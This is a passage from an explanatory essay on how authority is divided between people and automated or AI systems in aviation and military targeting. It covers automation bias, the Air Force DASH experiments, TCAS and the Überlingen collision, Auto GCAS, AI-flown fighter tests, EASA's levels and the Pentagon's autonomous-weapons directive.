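| 70% | 80% | 81.5% | 74.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

In this example, the recommendation is the better choice when the aid is right more than about 91% of the time. Below about 77%, the pilots would do better with no aid than with the recommendation. An engineer who tested the aid only on cases it handled correctly would always prefer the recommendation.

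Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine although other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator study that looked for both errors in airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. In one event, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. The pilots tended to shut the engine down anyway, and some later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. The researchers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check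 the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

The pilots in the simulator could have rejected the fire message, and they had instruments that showed it was wrong, but being formally answerable did not make them look at those instruments. This weakens the assumption that a human with full authority is an effective safeguard.

### Machine-generated plans in the DASH experiments

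In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They tested software that recommended actions to battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control centres or airborne radar aircraft. The software could not carry out any of these actions itself.

Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, took part in DASH 2 that summer near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. They had two weeks to build tools that matched a target with the best available weapon. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people did without them, with comparable accuracy. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share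 of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gave a more cautious account. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. Claude blamed the short preparation time and expected later versions to account for such details.

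Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person checking all of one company's solutions in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. So a person or another program must choose the few that a commander sees. Whoever writes the rule for that choice affects the decision, as with the warning receiver's screen.

DASH 3 followed in September, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The software now had to plan sequences of actions, such as a bomber's attack with refuelling and support from other aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (dated 5 January 2026 by Nellis Air Force Base), the Air Force's official account, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort. He said the tools produced plans in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically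 valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

The comparison favours the machines, partly because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training did not usually cover this kind of scenario, so the people may also have done worse than they would on a familiar problem. Henley's article does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were.

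The most important limitation is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a bad recommendation from DASH 2 had been a weapon unsuited to cloud. The 97% figure therefore does not show whether the tools had stopped making that mistake. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but a plan that makes sense can still fail in bad weather.

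Even at 97%, a set of ten plans would include at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time, if the errors are independent. An experienced operator might spot it easily. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical before taking part, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators a starting point to build on. By her account, they did more than approve or reject the machine's answer, but starting from its plan may have made them less likely to think of a quite different one.

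Ohlund stressed that people would make the final decisions. The DASH tools evaluated many courses of action and could contribute most of a plan, but the published accounts do not describe any way for them to challenge an operator who chose a different course. They had a smaller part in decisions than the designers of the Pilot's Associate had wanted for their system in 1986.

### Starsage, an AI air battle manager

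Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that the US Air Force and Navy tested Starsage, a system from the company Raft, with F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s during a joint exercise in August 2025. Starsage spoke directly to the pilots and did some of the work of a human air battle manager, who watches radar and intelligence reports, briefs pilots on the enemy and tells them where to fly.

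The pilots checked in with Starsage, which compared their reports with the day's orders and told them enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. Later they asked it to assess the threat, and it reported a single group of five enemy aircraft. The sensor data were simulated. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and the pilots could ask for a person at any time.

One of these messages reported that a condition for the mission had been met, and the other described the enemy's formation. Despite the headline, neither gave a pilot an instruction. Both were closer to the Phantom's launch light than to an instruction to turn left, although Starsage could assemble far more information. The system may also have given directions during the exercise, but the article does not describe any.

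Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said that Starsage improved accuracy and let pilots make decisions in seconds that had once taken minutes. The article gives no timings or error rates to support these vendor claims, and it quotes no Air Force or Navy official. Mishra also said that such technology would have prevented the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington earlier that year. According to the article, however, the helicopter's pilots never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner because another transmission blocked it, so better advice would have helped only if it had reached them.

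A human battle manager serves several pilots at once, but Starsage could give each pilot his own adviser, a role close to that of the Phantom's back-seater. In *Building R2-D2*, Pietrucha (2023), who flew in the back seats of the F-4G and the F-15E, argues that a machine crew member must train with its human crew for the missions they will fly together, as a new back-seater would. It must also follow what other pilots say on the radio, because data links show where aircraft are but not what their pilots intend.

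Pietrucha expects aircrew to distrust a machine that has not trained with them, and thinks they would be right to. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, one pilot turned his assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger.

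## Authority: when the machine's word or action comes first

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is far simpler software than the AI assistant in DARPA's test, but airline pilots have much less freedom to ignore it than the test pilot had to turn off his assistant. Since 2003, international rules have required them to follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. The change followed a collision in which one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller.

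### How TCAS chooses

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that identify them to ground radar. The delay before the reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its height. TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how long the crew have before a possible collision.

At normal cruising heights, it gives a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain and a resolution advisory when about 35 remain. If two airliners are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute, they are 12 miles apart at the first advisory and just under 9 at the second. The traffic advisory is an alert that prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. The resolution advisory is a recommendation to climb, descend or limit the rate of climb or descent.

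TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by calculating the vertical gap that each would produce, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two sets exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS compares courses of action in each encounter, which the Phantom's warning receivers never did. But it has no information about weather, aircraft without working transponders or the controller's plans.

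### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar display. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. This account comes from the German accident investigators' 2004 report.

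| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
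| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either source would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below it. They collided because each crew followed a different source and both instructions were to descend.

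The Russian captain had grounds for his choice. The aircraft's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as a backup, and international rules did not state clearly which had priority. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had almost collided because of the same kind of conflict.

### A machine that outranks the controller

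In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air traffic, ruled that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once they report the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change their path until they report that the conflict is over.

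The rule puts TCAS ahead of the controller because TCAS is faster and the sets in the two aircraft can coordinate without a person in between. The controller has a better picture in most respects, since he or she can see aircraft much farther away and knows where they are going. But each crew also needs to rely on the other, and the two usually cannot talk in time. They can be safer when everyone follows one fairly crude source than when they have two good sources and no agreed order of priority between them.

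Aviation authorities also rank some cockpit warnings above TCAS. If a stall or ground-proximity warning comes at the same time as a TCAS advisory to descend, the crew must deal with the stall or the ground first. TCAS takes priority over the controller only on whether to climb or descend, and only for about half a minute.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale does not capture this authority. Inagaki rated TCAS advice at level 4, a suggestion, but the rule does not let the crew reject it merely because they prefer the controller's plan.

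The crew and TCAS do not share the decision either, because the crew have no time to weigh climbing against descending. They are more like the Phantom pilot whose back-seater shouted "break left", since both follow a rule agreed in advance. The Phantom pilot could have dropped that rule by telling his back-seater before the next flight, but an airline crew cannot opt out of an international procedure.

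When Inagaki wrote in 2003, TCAS had no connection to the controls. In 2009 European regulators approved an Airbus autopilot function that flies the advisory. On aircraft with this function, the pilots supervise the manoeuvre instead of flying it, and they can still disconnect the autopilot. The controller's position did not change, because crews already had to follow the advisory when they flew by hand.

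### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. Hard turns drain blood from the brain and can make a pilot pass out, and a pilot at night or in cloud can lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began adding to its F-16s in 2014, takes the controls in such cases and pulls up.

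The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continuously calculates the escape path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5g. As long as that path clears the ground with a margin, the system does nothing. When the path is about to touch the terrain, the system flies the escape and then returns control to the pilot.

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second towards flat ground loses 125 metres of height every second. Once a 5g pull-up has begun, it needs about 210 metres to level out. A computer that could apply 5g instantly could wait until that height, less than two seconds before impact. A warning to a pilot who needs two seconds to react would have to come 250 metres higher.

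Those extra 250 metres matter because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Suppose that in 10,000 such dives one pilot is unconscious. At the height where a warning would have to sound, 500 of the others might still be diving and intending to pull out. At the last possible moment, perhaps two would be. The early warning would then be needed in one case out of 501 and the late pull-up in one out of three, because waiting gives nearly every conscious pilot time to pull out himself.

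The developers ranked their requirements in the same spirit, putting doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. A pilot can override a pull-up by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick, which satisfies McDaniel's rule that one action should be enough. If the system had to wait for the pilot's consent, it could not save a pilot who was unconscious.

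The Phantom's nearest equivalent was a light on the radar altimeter, which measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The pilot chose a height, and the light came on when the aircraft went below it. A light set to 150 metres would have come on about 60 metres too low for a 5g recovery from the dive in the example. The light also gave no warning of a hillside ahead. Even when it came on in time, the pilot had to see it, understand it and pull up, so it could not help a pilot who had passed out.

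In 2016 a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g, and his F-16 rolled into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS began the pull-up while the student was still coming round. The instructor understood the danger but could not move the student's controls.

*Teaming Up With AI* (Seck, 2023) puts the number of pilots saved at 11. Tallies of 11 pilots listed ten aircraft, because one was a two-seater. Investigators can be fairly confident about such cases because the aircraft's recorders show a dive that would have ended in a crash, although one or two pilots might have woken in time.

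### How pilots came to accept it

Seck reports that false alarms and needless pull-ups annoyed pilots at first, and that some turned the system off, as some Phantom crews had done with their warning receivers. It built up a record of saves only after engineers improved it and commanders made pilots use it. So at the start, its authority came partly from commanders ordering pilots to use it before they trusted it.

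Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. In the first year's results, most pilots trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and their trust grew when they heard that it had saved lives. They tended to blame faults on hardware. Older pilots had once laughed at men who let a computer drop their bombs, but the researchers found, to their surprise, that an activation of Auto-GCAS did not harm a pilot's reputation.

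The interviews also pointed to a possible side effect. Two marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as a pull-up approaches, and the researchers thought that pilots who could see how much room was left might use more of it. Only flight records could establish whether pilots went lower, because interviews show what pilots believe about their flying.

Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a Navy officer quoted by Seck, describes Auto GCAS as a computer co-pilot that F-16 pilots already fly with. The comparison is fair in that both can take the controls, but a human co-pilot would compare several ways out of a dive and might have objected to it earlier. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre and one condition for using it, so it can override a pilot without comparing alternatives, just as the propeller device on the Nord 262 could act without anyone's agreement.

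### Software that flies the aircraft

Much more capable software has received less authority. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight companies fought simulated air battles. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, explains that the best programs learned by playing against themselves, faster than real time and without human input. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but the simulation gave it the opponent's exact position at all times, which no real aircraft has.

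DARPA and the Air Force next moved such programs into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The first flights took place in December 2022 from Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a safety pilot aboard. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other, and according to DARPA the safety pilots never had to take over in these fights.

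The test team decided what the software would attempt and set its limits, such as how close it could come to the other aircraft. The software chose the turns, climbs and speeds. Any shots were simulated. DARPA did not publish who won, so the flights show that the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, but not how it would do against a human in a real fight.

Sweden's Saab and the German company Helsing ran tests that were closer to a real engagement. According to Saab, Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a pilot aboard who could take back control. The flights tested combat beyond visual range, and the opponent on the third was a real Gripen D. Centaur reportedly manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. Saab did not report launching a missile. Both companies have a product to promote.

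In the F-4E, the pilot steered to the aim dot himself, whereas in the Gripen flights the software steered and the pilot controlled the trigger. He also depended on the software's advice to fire. Had he been flying the approach, he might have noticed that the target was behaving oddly or that the geometry was poor. A pilot who has only watched may have to judge the cue to fire from a few symbols.

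Software that helps a pilot evade missiles would have a part in the decision that Phantom crews faced over North Vietnam. Developments Today's *AI Takes the Stick in a Life-or-Death Moment* reports that US Air Force test pilots used AI to evade an incoming missile in a live exercise. The software worked out a manoeuvre and flew it after the pilot approved. The article is weak evidence because it is an unsigned rewrite of a Defense One story, does not name the aircraft or specify whether anyone fired a real missile, and gives no source for its performance figures.

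Even so, the reported procedure shows a difficulty with requiring the pilot's consent. According to the article, a pilot has three to five seconds to react to a fast missile, and the software calculates a plan in under a tenth of a second. If the pilot takes a second and a half to read and approve the plan, he uses 30 to 50 percent of the available time. He can hardly check the plan in that time, so his approval keeps him only formally in charge, and the delay makes escape harder. The article calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but that term describes a person who watches a machine and can stop it, whereas in this procedure the machine waits for the pilot's approval.

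| Flights | Who set the goal | Who chose the manoeuvre | Who decided to shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | The test team | The software | Simulated shots only |
| Centaur in the Gripen E, 2025 | The test team and the pilot | The software | The pilot, on the software's cue |
| Missile evasion, as reported | The pilot and the test team | The software, with the pilot's approval | No shot involved |

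DARPA intended a division of this kind. In its description, which Moscioni quotes, a human may set the overall strategy, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. The human's tasks carry the most responsibility, but they are not always the ones a machine does worst, since an F-14's computer was already ranking targets in the 1970s.

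### Europe's levels for civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to classify into levels how people and AI may work together in civil aviation. It has no authority over military aircraft, but its levels separate a helpful tool from a teammate more carefully than most such classifications do. The levels appear in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), and the rules EASA proposed in November 2025 cover the first two.

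| Level | Relationship | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance | Helps the human gather and interpret information |
| 1B | Assistance | Helps the human choose a decision or action |
| 2A | Teaming: cooperation | Takes decisions and acts within tasks assigned in advance, to serve the human's goal |
| 2B | Teaming: collaboration | Works with the human towards a shared goal, and the two can change who does what as they go |
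| 3A | Advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a human who steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Advanced automation | Decides and acts without human supervision |

A warning receiver with machine learning would belong at EASA's level 1A, and the software that planned attacks for Air Force battle managers at 1B. Centaur's manoeuvring looks most like 2A, because the pilot handed it a defined task and could take the task back. EASA does not assess any of these systems, so these placements are only comparisons.

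Collaboration, Level 2B, comes closest to a shared decision. At this level, EASA expects the human and the AI to have a common understanding of the situation, communicate, and solve problems together. Such an AI would compare options and could propose an alternative to the pilot's plan. If the pilot had to respond to that proposal before going on, the AI would have some part in the decision.

It would still not be coequal, because none of EASA's levels gives the human and the AI equal say. EASA describes the human's authority as full at level 2A and partial at 2B, but at 2B the human still oversees the AI and can override it. At level 3, the human has less authority and a smaller part in the decision.

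The table does not cover TCAS, because EASA wrote the levels for machine learning and TCAS runs on fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The most advanced AI teammate at level 2B would have to yield to the pilot, while TCAS, an older and simpler system, can require the pilot to disregard a controller.

### The American directive on weapons

The main policy for American weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that encourages faster military use of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No replacement appears to have been made public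 by early October.

The directive classifies weapons mainly by the human's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An autonomous weapon that operators can step in and stop is called operator-supervised.

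Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, put selected targets in order and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The F-14's numbered firing order would qualify. A release computer like the Phantom's would also qualify if the directive covered unguided bombs.

The directive therefore treats a choice as the operator's even when the machine may have heavily shaped it. If software shows an operator five targets out of fifty and he picks one, he has selected the target, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. The directive may not cover software that only recommends plans, since it excludes systems that are not weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls on the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that plan operations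 would fit.

The same article gives examples of armed forces giving a weapon less authority than its abilities would allow. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but its operators use it as a semi-autonomous weapon and approve each engagement. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy drone was finding and attacking radars without an operator choosing the target in the early 1990s, long before modern AI. A Harpy recognises a radar's signal in much the way a warning receiver does, but its users also gave it the authority to attack.

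The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to another Congressional Research Service paper (2026), this means that a person must assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people think it does.

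Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The same targeting software could therefore go through different approval procedures depending on whether it was used to defend a ship or to find and attack tanks.

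Approval of a target can also become out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation allows the swarm to search for single tanks that might have belonged to it. A Phantom pilot held down the bomb button for just over a second, so the situation had little time to change, and he could let go if it did.

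The directive does not treat a machine as the operator's equal. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets the operator has selected. An autonomous weapon may control a particular engagement alone, but it then acts in place of the human, under permission given earlier, and the two do not decide together. The people who authorise, direct or operate either kind must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, personnel remain responsible for how they use AI and must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

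Military planners are considering giving machines more authority. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts can both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. If such systems are adopted, the human who now starts an attack would instead have to notice in time that one should be stopped.
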